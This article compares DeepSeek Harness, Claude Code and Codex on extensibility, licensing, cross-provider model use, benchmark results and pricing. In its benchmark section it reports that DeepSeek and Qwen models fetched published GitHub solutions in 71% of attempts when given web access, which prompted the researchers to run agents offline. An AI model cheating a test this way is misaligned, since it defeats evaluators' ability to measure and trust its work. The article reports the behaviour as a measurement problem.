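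The saving can be large because the harness sends the whole history at every step. With the illustrative numbers from the first section (7,000 tokens of fixed text and 1,000 more per step), five tool calls and a final reply take six steps and 57,000 input tokens. Replacing the five calls with one program cuts this to two steps and 15,000 tokens, if the program and its output are no longer than an ordinary step. The saving in money would be smaller, since most of the repeated text is cached input.

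Code mode works best when the model can plan its calls in advance, such as when it searches twenty files for the same word. It helps less when each action depends on the previous result. In the auth.ts example, the model had to read the code before it could write the fix, so a single program wouldn't have been enough.

Minimal mode is for measuring what the model can do with as little help as possible. DeepSeek used it to test V4-Pro on public coding benchmarks, so some of the published scores are for the model with two tools, not the full program that most people use. The same model might score higher or lower in Standard mode.

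Creator mode is the closest thing to a product version of the paper's idea of a harness that changes itself. In this mode, the agent can see which plugins are running, try a new one in memory and then save it. Version 0.2.1-alpha.1, released in early October, added a button to the plugin manager that opens Creator mode.

### What users can change in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex can also be extended in similar ways. Hightower credits Anthropic with most of the vocabulary, including MCP, skills, plugins and hooks, which other harnesses then adopted. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed event, such as before every tool call. Codex also has all four, and Anthropic still adjusts them in Claude Code's regular updates.

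But "plugin" means something different in Codex. According to *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH*, a Codex plugin is a folder of files, such as skills, MCP connection settings and hook scripts. Codex reads these files and starts separate processes as needed. A DeepSeek Harness plugin is code that runs inside the harness, where it can keep information in memory and call other plugins directly.

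Almost anyone can write a Codex plugin, since it only means putting the right files in a folder. To write a DeepSeek Harness plugin, a developer has to understand how Cordis starts and stops it, declare its dependencies and sometimes write clean-up code, but the plugin can change how the harness works. In Codex, the agent loop is part of the compiled program. Hooks can alter a prompt before it goes to the model or process a result afterwards, but changing the loop itself requires editing the source code and building a new version.

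The blog post says that all other harnesses have a fixed loop, but it examined only Codex's code. Claude Code has since moved closer to DeepSeek's approach. Around the start of October, Anthropic introduced Mods, pieces of JavaScript or TypeScript that run inside Claude Code. A Mod can observe, modify or take over what happens when the model calls a tool, the user submits a prompt or the program draws its interface. One of Anthropic's examples shows how full the context is as a weather forecast, with sunshine when there is plenty of room and storms when there isn't. Another shows the likely consequences of a risky command before the user approves it.

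Cui congratulated Anthropic and said the two companies' ideas were converging. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek added an experimental layer for running Claude Code Mods in DeepSeek Harness, to test its claim that Mods can do roughly a subset of what its own plugins can do. Three of Anthropic's examples work through this layer, but the documentation lists four Mods that come with Claude Code as not runnable, because DeepSeek Harness doesn't yet provide some of the events and interface functions they need. DeepSeek could probably add these, so the claim may well be true of the architecture, but users can't yet simply move their Mods across.

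| What a user wants to do | DeepSeek Harness | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect tools through MCP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add skills | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run scripts at fixed events | Yes, including hooks written for the other two | Yes | Yes |
| Run their own code inside the harness | Yes | Yes, with Mods | No, as of August |
| Replace the agent loop | Yes, in the configuration | No, but Mods can take over single steps | Only by changing the source code |

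Most people won't need the last row. The blog post's author spent a long time looking for an everyday task, other than replacing the loop, in which DeepSeek's type of plugin was clearly better, and couldn't find one. For someone who only wants to write code, Cordis adds machinery with little benefit. It helps people who build agents for others or experiment with new kinds of loop. Creator mode could widen this group, because it matters less that plugins are hard to write when the agent writes them.

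Plugins inside the harness can also do more damage when they fail. In early November, developers complained that a new version of DeepSeek Harness could break their plugins and even stop the whole program from starting. Cui replied that DeepSeek was improving compatibility and planned an official plugin marketplace. Cordis can remove a plugin cleanly and check that the services it needs are available, but this helps little if an update has changed how one of those services works.

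## What is open about each of the three tools?

DeepSeek Harness and Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, are open source under similarly permissive licenses, while Claude Code is closed source. DeepSeek differs from OpenAI and Anthropic mainly in that it also publishes the weights of its main models.

| Layer | DeepSeek Harness | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Open source (MIT licence) | Command-line program is open source (Apache 2.0 licence) | Proprietary |
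| Weights of the company's main models | Published | Secret | Secret |
| Choice of model | Any compatible provider, through a settings page | OpenAI by default, others through a configuration file | Claude by default, others through a changed address |
| Service behind the API | DeepSeek's own, but anyone can host the same models | OpenAI and companies it authorizes | Anthropic and companies it authorizes |
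| Who decides on changes | DeepSeek, but anyone may publish a modified version | OpenAI, but anyone may publish a modified version | Anthropic |

### Licences

DeepSeek's harness uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. One Linux sandbox component uses the BSD licence instead, which has much the same terms. The Apache 2.0 licence in OpenAI's Codex repository also grants permission to use the contributors' relevant patents. A company could build a commercial product on either harness, but it couldn't run its own copy of Codex's cloud version, because that also depends on OpenAI's servers.

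Claude Code causes more confusion because it has a public repository on GitHub. Its licence file reserves all rights and refers users to Anthropic's commercial terms, according to *Is Claude Code Open Source?*, a guide from July 2026. Anthropic's documentation has a similar notice. Morph's article, also titled *Is Claude Code Open Source?*, agrees about the licence but says that the public repository makes the code "inspectable". That is doubtful, because Anthropic accidentally shipped a file on 31 March 2026 that exposed 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source. This was considered a leak, which suggests that the repository did not already contain those lines.

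DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* forbids using DeepSeek Harness "or its derivatives" for military purposes, cyberattacks, harassment and several other things. The software's MIT licence contains no such limits. If the policy is binding, DeepSeek Harness isn't fully open source, because the standard definition of open source rules out restrictions on the field of use; otherwise, the policy is only a request. Whether it is binding won't matter to most users, but a company with military customers would need legal advice.

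The published source was also slightly behind the program at first. On 16 August, the prebuilt package was at version 0.1.0-rc.6, but the public code history stopped at rc.5, so anyone who installed the package that day couldn't trace it to a specific version of the source code.

### Who decides on changes

An open-source licence gives people the right to change their own copy, but the owner can still refuse to include their changes in the official version. On 14 August, Hightower found that DeepSeek had switched off issues (public bug reports) and pull requests (proposed code changes) in its repository. DeepSeek asked for feedback and bug reports through GitHub's discussion pages instead. Morph reports that Claude Code's repository has public issues and pull requests, even though Claude Code is not open source.

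Plugins partly make up for this. Fidanov (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Harness Review* that DeepSeek removed a terminal interface from the repository a week before the launch, and outside developers replaced it with plugins in less than a week. They didn't need DeepSeek's approval or their own version of the whole program. But an outsider who finds a fault in a core component can report it and fix it in a private copy, and then has to maintain that copy until DeepSeek makes the same repair.

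### What open weights add

With the weights, anyone who has enough hardware can run the model without DeepSeek or train it further. They can't rebuild it from scratch, because DeepSeek hasn't published the training data. OpenAI has also released some open-weight models, but not its flagships.

Running DeepSeek's models independently takes a lot of hardware. Bernstein's *DeepSeek V4 (Flash + Pro)*, a guide to doing so, lists 284 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) for V4-Flash and 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro. V4-Flash uses only 13 billion of them for any one token and V4-Pro 49 billion, but each model normally needs all its parameters in memory. At 4 bits per parameter, which is already strong compression, V4-Flash takes up 142 gigabytes and V4-Pro 800. A standard Nvidia H100, a processor for data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so V4-Pro would need at least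 ten of them for its parameters alone, plus more memory for the context.

Bernstein suggests running V4-Flash on a single H100. By the same arithmetic, that would require even stronger compression or keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory. AMD's *Running DeepSeek V4 Flash with ds4* explains how to run the model locally, so a well-equipped enthusiast can use V4-Flash at home, though not V4-Pro.

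Most people benefit from open weights because they can choose who runs the model. DeepInfra, the hosting company that published Fidanov's review, offers both V4 models from data centres in the United States. Someone who wants to use DeepSeek's model without sending code to DeepSeek can use a host like this. Other companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, also offer Claude and OpenAI's flagship models, but only by agreement with the models' makers.

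### Other companies' models in DeepSeek Harness

When DeepSeek Harness first opens, it asks for a DeepSeek API key. Users can skip this screen and choose another provider in the settings, though DeepakNess' *Trying the New DeepSeek Harness* at first took the request to mean that the tool works only with DeepSeek's service. The listed providers include Anthropic and OpenAI, with the addresses and models already filled in. For a provider that isn't listed, the user enters an address, a key, at least one model and the request format.

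The request format defines how a harness writes its messages to a model, including the field names, where the standing instructions go, and how the model calls a tool. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have their own. DeepSeek Harness has one component for DeepSeek's service and another, based on an open-source library called pi-ai, that translates for the other providers.

The translation can go wrong even if the address and key are correct. If DeepSeek Harness doesn't recognize an address, it formats requests as it would for OpenAI. Many services imitate OpenAI's format without accepting all of it. For example, OpenAI accepts a limit on response length named "max_completion_tokens", but some services accept only the older name, "max_tokens", and reject the request. Fidanov had to correct this in a settings file because the settings page had no field for it. A mismatch can also go unnoticed.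 Fidanov cites a case where one run took 422 seconds and a similar one 153, because the software had misidentified the model's reasoning format.

DeepSeek Harness still defaults to DeepSeek's service in some cases. When Fidanov ran a single task in the mode without an interface, the program connected to DeepSeek's service unless the settings named another default model. The main functions don't require a DeepSeek key, but users who want to avoid DeepSeek's service should check each way of starting the program.

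DeepSeek Harness can also call Claude Code or Codex as a subagent through optional plugins. The plugins install the other company's program, so the user only has to log in. The subagent starts with only a written task and the current folder. One setting runs Claude Code in plan mode, so a user could have Claude plan a difficult change and leave the editing to a cheaper model.

### DeepSeek's models in Claude Code and Codex

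It also works the other way round. DeepSeek runs a service that accepts Anthropic's request format, so Claude Code can use it in place of Anthropic's. DeepSeek's *Integrate with Claude Code* describes the setup:

1. The user changes two settings in Claude Code, the address of the service and the key.
2. Claude Code sends its requests to DeepSeek in the same format as before.
3. If a request still names a Claude model, DeepSeek substitutes one of its own. Names that begin with "claude-opus" go to V4-Pro, and Sonnet and Haiku names go to the cheaper deepseek-flash.
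4. The response comes back in Anthropic's format, and Claude Code runs any tools it requests.

Claude Code can work with other companies' models, although Fidanov's comparison table lists its models as "Anthropic only", which is how Anthropic sells it. Modular's *Anthropic-compatible API* explains that any provider can copy Anthropic's API format, and that existing agent loops then keep working "largely unchanged".

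DeepSeek's *Using the Anthropic API* lists many fields that its service ignores or rejects. Some hardly matter. For example, DeepSeek ignores the marks that tell Anthropic which text to cache, but it still reports cached input. The lack of image support in V4-Pro matters more. If a user pastes a screenshot of a broken web page, the service replaces it with a short text saying that the image is unsupported, and the model has to work without seeing the page. The flash model does accept images.

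DeepSeek added support for OpenAI's newer request format "to meet the demand for Codex", according to its *Using the Responses API*. DeepSeek's *Integrate with Codex* provides a script that backs up the user's configuration, adds the DeepSeek models and can later restore the original settings. The models then appear in the terminal program, the VS Code extension and the ChatGPT desktop app, because all three read the same configuration.

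The script also installs standing instructions for the model, which begin, "You are Codex, an agent based on GPT-5." DeepSeek's model is therefore told that it is a competitor's model. This is harmless, but it shows how much of an agent's character comes from the harness. The next section covers whether a model also does better or worse work in another company's harness.

Subscriptions are harder to move to another harness than models are. Many people use Claude or ChatGPT through a monthly plan and don't have an API key. *Providers*, from the documentation of Pi, another open-source harness, says that OpenAI officially endorses using a ChatGPT plan in Pi. With a Claude plan, work in an outside harness counts as "extra usage". Anthropic's terms also limit which login methods other tools may use, and the company reserves the right to enforce this without notice. So Claude subscribers have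 a reason to stay with Claude Code that is unrelated to its quality.

### What "rival" means when the parts are separable

Because people can choose the harness and the model separately, the maker of the harness doesn't always get the money.

| Harness | Model and where it runs | Who receives the payment for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | DeepSeek's model, on DeepSeek's service | DeepSeek |
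| DeepSeek Harness | Claude, on Anthropic's service | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek Harness | V4-Pro, on DeepInfra's service | DeepInfra |
| DeepSeek Harness | V4-Flash, on the user's own machine | Nobody |

DeepSeek can therefore gain paying customers who never install its harness. It was already courting them before August with its instructions for Codex, which predate DeepSeek Harness. An early version lists V4-Pro support as coming "in early August". DeepSeek Harness can also bring revenue to Anthropic or OpenAI. A 20 August commentary in 钛媒体 describes this as DeepSeek voluntarily giving up control. DeepSeek did give up control over the choice of model, but it still controls the official code and the defaults.

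Fidanov goes further, arguing that the three tools don't compete for one place on a user's computer, since DeepSeek Harness can call the other two. DeepInfra benefits if people believe this, because it sells access to open models that they can use alongside Claude. Still, there is some truth in it. *Trying the New DeepSeek Harness* describes adding the program to a collection that already included Claude Code and two other harnesses, and calls it "not a replacement yet". But most people will probably do most of their work in one harness, and many will accept its defaults. Users who accept every default pay DeepSeek in DeepSeek Harness and Anthropic in Claude Code. The companies compete to supply that main harness, even though users can mix the parts.

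### Models on the user's own machine

As of 16 August, DeepSeek Harness had no dedicated support for local models. A search of DeepSeek's code that day found no mention of Ollama, vLLM or other common software for running them. Users could still connect a local model through a program like Ollama, which can act as a server on their computer and accept requests in OpenAI's format, by entering the server's address as a custom provider.

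Ollama has since made this easier with a single command that installs DeepSeek Harness if necessary, connects it to a model chosen through Ollama and keeps the settings in a separate file. Web search still needs Ollama's cloud service, so a user who wants to keep all data on the computer can't use it. The agent's other tools can still use the internet even when the model runs locally.

### OpenCode, an independent alternative

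Programmers who wanted an open-source coding agent with a free choice of models already had one before DeepSeek Harness. OpenCode, which also has an MIT licence, runs in the terminal and comes from a team that doesn't develop a major model of its own. Domus Docs' *OpenCode*, a set of configuration notes, says the tool supports more than 75 model providers and lists three programs for running models locally. The OpenCode team sells access to models, including DeepSeek's, through a subscription called OpenCode Go, but users can choose a different provider.

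DeepSeek Harness adds little to this in licensing or choice of model. According to Fidanov, its advantages over OpenCode are that developers can replace even the agent loop through configuration and that it can call Claude Code and Codex. Replacing the loop in OpenCode would mean maintaining a modified copy of the program. Fidanov also came to like the browser interface because every setting was easy to find.

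Even so, Fidanov called OpenCode "the better daily driver" in September, because it was more mature and its faults were well known. At the time, it was the safer option for someone who only wanted to write code with a model of their choice. DeepSeek has since released the desktop app, which makes its harness easier to start but leaves its reliability uncertain.

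## Do agents do better work in one harness than in another?

When testers change the harness but keep the model fixed, an agent usually completes about as many programming tasks as before. Changing the model makes a much bigger difference. There are exceptions, some of them large, but a harness that does badly with one model may do well with another.

### The same model in three harnesses

The most careful test is by Liu and Han, from October 2026. They ran six Chinese models and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness whose only tool runs commands, but didn't include Codex. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and it passes if the repaired code passes the benchmark's tests. Liu and Han dropped eight tasks whose tests need a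 website and divided the rest into 45 hard tasks, which annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, and 447 easier ones.

The table gives the number of hard tasks passed out of 45. Several numbers in one cell are repeated runs of the same combination.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37 and 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 | 24 and 23 |
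| HY4-Preview | 26 and 24 | 21 and 24 | 23 and 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21 and 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20 and 18 | 18 and 18 | 22 and 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 and 18 | 17 and 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43) and 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 | 11 and 10 |

Each harness does best with some of the models. Averaged over all seven models, Claude Code is 0.4 percentage points ahead of mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 ahead of OpenCode, but either gap could easily be due to chance. Four of the models also attempted the 447 easier tasks, which gives twelve pairwise comparisons of harnesses. In eight of these, Liu and Han could rule out with reasonable confidence a true difference of more than 5 points.

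Claude Code reaches the Chinese models through a translation layer, which might have put it at a disadvantage. If the layer was the problem, Claude Code should have come out ahead with Claude Opus 5.5, which needs no translation. With that model, it didn't lead on the hard tasks, and its lead of about 2 points on the easier ones could be chance.

Liu and Han also changed Claude Code itself, using the older model Claude Opus 5. The unmodified program passed 35 or 36 of the hard tasks. It passed 36 and 37 without its file-editing tools, and 34 without the shell. A release from a year earlier also passed 34. The result without the shell is surprising because the model could not run tests on its repairs.

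### Why the comparison needs a rerun

An agent's results vary even when the setup stays the same. The model generates text partly at random, and a different word early in a task can lead to a different fix. Liu and Han cite a study that ran the same setup ten times and got pass rates up to 6 points apart.

The HY4-Preview row shows how a single run can mislead. In the first run, the model passed 26 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 21 in OpenCode, a gap of 11 points. In the second run, it passed 24 in all three harnesses.

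Running the same model again in the same harness shows how much results vary by chance, so testers can check whether changing the harness makes a larger difference. For each pair of runs, Liu and Han counted the tasks that passed in one and failed in the other. On the hard tasks, the median share was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of harness and 26% for a change of model. The sets of files that agents edited were also about as similar after a change of harness as after a rerun. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the similarity was 0.80 for a rerun, 0.79 for a change of harness and 0.74 for a change of model.

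If one harness were better at certain tasks, it should succeed at them again in the next run. Liu and Han tested this with the two Qwen models. In twelve cases, exactly one of the two harnesses being compared succeeded at a task in each run. The same harness succeeded both times in five of those cases and the result reversed in the other seven, which is about what chance would produce.

Because two runs typically disagree on about 13% of tasks, small tests can't detect much. On 45 tasks, that is about six disagreements. If the harnesses are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the probability that all six favour the same harness is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. A six-task lead, or 13 points, therefore barely meets the usual 5% standard for a significant result. A split of five to one doesn't meet it, because a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. With 445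 tasks, a single pair of runs would detect a true difference of 5 points about four times in five.

Results from a large test can also be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the easier tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. With both runs combined, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

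None of this proves that harnesses are equally good, since the tests could easily have missed a difference of 3 points with a particular model. Liu and Han also kept the agents offline, because in early runs with web access the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published solution from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The restriction was necessary for a fair test, but it removed any advantage a harness might get from better web search.

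### Where the harness did matter

The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, where OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The probable cause is a limit on the length of a single model response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts ended with a response cut off. All but one failed, usually without any change to the code.

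Follow-up tests supported this explanation but didn't settle it. With a higher limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, just short of statistical significance. When OpenCode was given the same instruction to continue, its pass rate on a similar group of tasks rose only from 59% to 63%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The order reversed with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. OpenCode passed 27 hard tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, a lead of 14 points for OpenCode. These results would have given DeepSeek users a reason to choose OpenCode, at least for difficult work, and Qwen users a reason to avoid it. On the easier tasks, OpenCode's lead with DeepSeek was under 2 points.

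Harnesses might matter more in long tasks, because an agent has more time to go wrong. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 36 research and engineering tasks that allowed 2 to 12 hours each. The researchers ran three models three times each in Claude Code, OpenCode and the harness made by the model's developer. (Claude had only two harnesses, because Anthropic makes Claude Code.) Changing the harness moved a model's best score from three runs by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking of the models did not change.

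Average scores changed a little more. Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.019 higher in Codex than in Claude Code. Li and colleagues conclude that the harness mainly affects how consistently a model performs. That seems right for Kimi, but the gain for GPT-5.5 is too small to show much.

They also had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the instructions and hooks in Claude Code for another model, LongCat-2.0. After four rounds of changes, the average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used for tuning and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, but there was no clear gain on different kinds of task. These results give some support to DeepSeek's idea of letting developers build a harness for a particular type of work, but are less encouraging for the idea that one harness could be best at everything.

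### Studies that found larger gaps

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products, planning trips and preparing documents, with information from live websites. With OpenAI's low-cost GPT-5.6 Luna model, agents passed 32.5% of the tasks (25) in Codex, 22.1% in Goose, 20.8% in Pi and 13.0% (10) in Qwen Code. The gap between Codex and Qwen Code is too large to be due to chance alone.

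But the comparison wasn't equal. Codex ran with the model's reasoning effort, a setting for how much it thinks before it acts, on high. The other three harnesses ran on medium. The results with another model, GPT-6 Sol, show how much this can matter:

| Harness with GPT-6 Sol | Reasoning effort | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | High | 39.0% |
| Codex | Medium | 28.6% |
| Qwen Code | Medium | 32.5% |

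At equal effort, Qwen Code was slightly ahead. The effort setting probably also explains much of Codex's lead with Luna, but perhaps not all of it, since the other three harnesses all used medium effort with Luna and still differed by 9 points, or seven tasks. Huang and colleagues based these figures on one run per task. They repeated three Codex setups a month later, and the setups ranked in the same order by average score, but those repeats don't show how much results in Qwen Code or Goose would vary.

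*PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code with Codex on 510 patent tasks, such as finding earlier inventions and drafting applications. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over eight kinds of task.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.9 | 30.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.9 | 22.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 31.3 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5 | 18.8 |
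| MiniMax-M3 | 22.3 | 14.5 |
| Average | 30.3 | 25.4 |

With OpenAI's model, the harnesses scored 2 points apart. Most of the average gap comes from other companies' models, which often delivered no usable result in Codex and scored zero for those tasks. In the search for earlier inventions, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro delivered a result in 26% of cases in Codex and in every case in Claude Code. Hu and colleagues retried attempts that had failed to run but didn't repeat the successful ones, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance. Still, people who connect DeepSeek's models to Codex may find that they don't work reliably there.

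The third study, *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), compared seven general-purpose harnesses on 350 programming tasks. The best harness scored about 10 points higher than the worst with two of the three models, and 24 points higher with the third, Qwen 3.6-flash. The lowest scores came from GenericAgent, which its designers built to use few tokens. Without GenericAgent and a modified version of it, the gaps were between 4 and 10 points.

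Zheng and colleagues ran everything three times but published only the averages, so readers can't compare the gaps between harnesses with the variation between runs. Chance probably doesn't fully explain the gaps, because an average of three runs is steadier than a single run and the same harness, Hermes Agent, came first with all three models. Liu and Han may have found smaller differences partly because they tested harnesses designed for programming.

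Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 data analysis questions, and found no detectable difference between their three harnesses. So harnesses don't necessarily produce different results just because the task isn't programming.

How the agent hands in its work seems to matter more. In SWE-bench, the testers take whatever is in the project folder when the agent stops. In EverydayBench, the agent has to write a file in a prescribed format, and it gets zero if the file is missing or invalid. A model that doesn't work well with a harness can fail at this step and get no credit for the rest of its work.

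Zheng and colleagues found the same problem in programming. They first connected OpenClaw to the benchmark through a minimal connection that required the model to write its repair as a patch, a text that lists the exact lines to change. The benchmark couldn't apply 69% of these patches, often because of small errors such as a wrong line number, and the pass rate was 19.3%. When they let the model edit the files and generated the patch automatically, the pass rate rose to 71.2% with the same model and harness. A low score for a harness can therefore mean that the testers connected it badly.

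### Tests that include DeepSeek Harness

There seems to be no published test of DeepSeek Harness, Claude Code and Codex on the same tasks with the same model. The closest evidence comes from three studies that each include DeepSeek Harness or what is almost certainly the same program.

Liu and Han ran "DeepSeek's command-line harness" once on their 45 hard tasks with V4-Flash. They don't call it DeepSeek Harness, but its release number, 0.1.2-rc.1, falls between DeepSeek Harness's first August release and version 0.1.5 in September. V4-Flash did about as well in DeepSeek's harness, where it passed 21 tasks, as in Claude Code, where it passed 21 and 23. It passed 22 in mini-SWE-agent and 19 in OpenCode. DeepSeek's harness exited with an error in six of the 45 attempts, although three of those had already produced a repair that passed.

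Zheng and colleagues tested DeepSeek Harness by name. It came fourth out of seven with every model:

| Model | Hermes Agent (highest) | DeepSeek Harness | GenericAgent (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 73.1% | 69.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 62.8% | 56.8% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.7% | 76.5% | 71.5% |

DeepSeek Harness did not do relatively better with a DeepSeek model in this comparison, as would be expected if developing the models and harness together were already helping. It trailed Hermes Agent by 5.2 points with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and by 4.0 and 6.0 points with the other two models. It was also the slowest of the seven harnesses with V4.1-Flash, averaging 26 minutes per task. The time limit was an hour, so some of its failures may be timeouts.

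*HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), a technical report on efficient harnesses, compares DeepSeek Harness directly with Codex, with two runs of each. Codex succeeded in 10.4% and 9.0% of the 288 attempts in each run (30 and 26 successes), and DeepSeek Harness in 8.7% and 7.6% (25 and 22). Codex averaged 4.5 more successes per run, but its own total differed by four between its two runs. Even with the same model in both programs, a gap this small wouldn't show that Codex is better.

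*GameASG-Bench* (2026) leaves out DeepSeek Harness but uses a DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, to compare Claude Code and Codex. The model attempted 47 game-building tasks in each harness and completed 18 in each. Only ten tasks were completed in both, so the results differed on 34% of the tasks, compared with 13% in Liu and Han's test. The two harnesses may suit different games, or building a game may be less predictable than repairing a bug. Repeating the test would help distinguish these explanations.

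So there is no good evidence that DeepSeek Harness makes a model better or worse at programming than Claude Code or Codex does. The tests also used early versions of DeepSeek Harness, the newest being a release candidate for version 0.2, and DeepSeek has changed the program since.

### The gap between the models

Most people use a harness with its maker's models, and the differences between these pairings are much larger. Whichever harness they used in Liu and Han's test, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 20 to 27. However, V4.1-Flash is one of DeepSeek's smaller models, and Liu and Han didn't test V4-Pro.

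*RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did include V4-Pro among the nine models it tested on the same 300 jobs in OpenCode. Each job was to build a web page from written instructions and screenshots of other pages, for example using the colours of one and the layout of another. GPT-6 Astra came first with 52.1 points out of 100, Claude Fable 5 scored 44.6 and V4-Pro scored 37.1.

The table compares the companies' models within one harness at a time.

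| Work | Harness | DeepSeek | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming tasks, out of 45 | Claude Code | V4.1-Flash: 23–24 | Opus 5.5: 36–37 | – |
| Easier programming tasks | Claude Code | V4.1-Flash: 83–84% | Opus 5.5: 94% | – |
| Patent work, out of 100 | Claude Code | V4-Pro: 27.5 | Opus 5: 36.7 | GPT-5.6-Sol: 34.8 |
| Web pages, out of 100 | OpenCode | V4-Pro: 37.1 | Fable 5: 44.6 | GPT-6 Astra: 52.1 |

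DeepSeek's models trail in every row, and the gap is wider on harder work. V4.1-Flash is about 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on the easier programming tasks and almost 30 points behind on the hard ones. Someone who mostly needs simple repairs might hardly notice the difference.

The web page scores show a similar pattern. V4-Pro met 71% of the individual requirements, slightly fewer than Fable 5 (72%) and GPT-6 Astra (76%). Its final score fell behind because its pages more often had a fault in something essential, such as a button that didn't work, and a page's final score couldn't exceed its score for essential functions. The test may also have been harder for V4-Pro because DeepSeek's service doesn't let it see images in Anthropic's request format. Still, V4-Pro scored only 11.1 without the screenshots, so it must have got some information from them.

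A better harness might make up for some of these weaknesses. In Li and colleagues' long tasks, V4-Pro often found a good solution and then spoiled it with later changes. Its final results kept only 80% of the best score it had reached, compared with 98% for Claude Opus 4.7. The harness the researchers tuned for LongCat-2.0 includes an instruction to return to the best version before finishing, which might help V4-Pro too. But they didn't test it with V4-Pro, and the tuned harness's gains were much smaller than the 0.24 gap between the study's strongest and weakest models.

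For people who keep the default models, choosing between these tools mainly means choosing between models, and the American ones are stronger. The gap may have widened since these tests, which did not include the newest American models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

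## What does a task cost in each tool?

DeepSeek Harness is free, so its users pay only for the model, by the token. People who use Claude Code or Codex can also pay by the token, or subscribe to a monthly plan. When each tool runs its own company's model, DeepSeek is much cheaper. In Liu and Han's tests, an attempt at a hard programming task in Claude Code cost about 4 cents with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 42 cents with Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus solved far more of the tasks, so it is better value if a failed attempt wastes more than a minute or two of a programmer's time.

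### Plans and limits

DeepSeek has no monthly fee or regular token allowance. Users top up a balance, and DeepSeek deducts the cost of each request. Anthropic and OpenAI include their coding agents in general subscriptions. The Codex prices and limits below and the Claude Pro price come from Morph's October guide.

| Monthly price | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Not included | Small GPT-6 Luna model, desktop app only |
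| $8 | – | Go: also Luna in the desktop app only |
| $20 | Pro | Plus: 15–160 messages per five hours with GPT-6.1 Sol, plus a weekly limit |
| $100 | Max: five times Pro's usage | Pro 100: weekly limit only |
| $200 or $500 | – | Pro 200 and Pro 500: larger allowances |

According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, Max has a five-hour usage limit, a weekly limit and a separate weekly limit for Fable, the company's most expensive model family. Ultra, a larger plan, has twice Max's weekly allowance and no five-hour limit for verified accounts. Max subscribers also get $100 of API credit a month, equal to the plan's price.

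Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its weekly limits in tokens, so subscribers can't calculate exactly what a task costs within a plan. Once they reach a limit, they can wait or pay for extra use. Anthropic charges its standard API rates for this, and OpenAI sells credits.

A Codex credit is worth 4 cents. For example, a million tokens of new input for GPT-6 Sol cost 50 credits in Codex and $2 on OpenAI's dollar price list. As of 1 December, OpenAI estimated that a typical Codex task with the newer GPT-6.2 Sol takes 2 to 15 credits, or 8 to 60 cents. It put the average cost of Codex at $100–$200 per developer per month.

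### DeepSeek's price changes

On 16 August, three days after the official release of V4-Pro, DeepSeek was still charging its old, very low prices. It then raised the prices of both V4 models and introduced a peak rate, twice the off-peak rate. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the peak hours in UTC, which in Beijing are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 on weekdays. Chinese office workers therefore pay the peak rate for most of their working day, while Americans rarely pay it.

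The price of cached input rose the most. For V4-Pro, it rose to 6 times the old price off-peak and 12 times at peak. The price of new input rose to 1.5 times the old price off-peak and 3 times at peak.

On 10 September, DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash and cut the price. DeepSeek explained that the new model's cache needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk storage. Off-peak input now costs almost as little as it did in mid-August, but output still costs more than twice what it did then.

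Prices are in dollars per million tokens. Where there are two, the first is off-peak and the second peak.

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, mid-August | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
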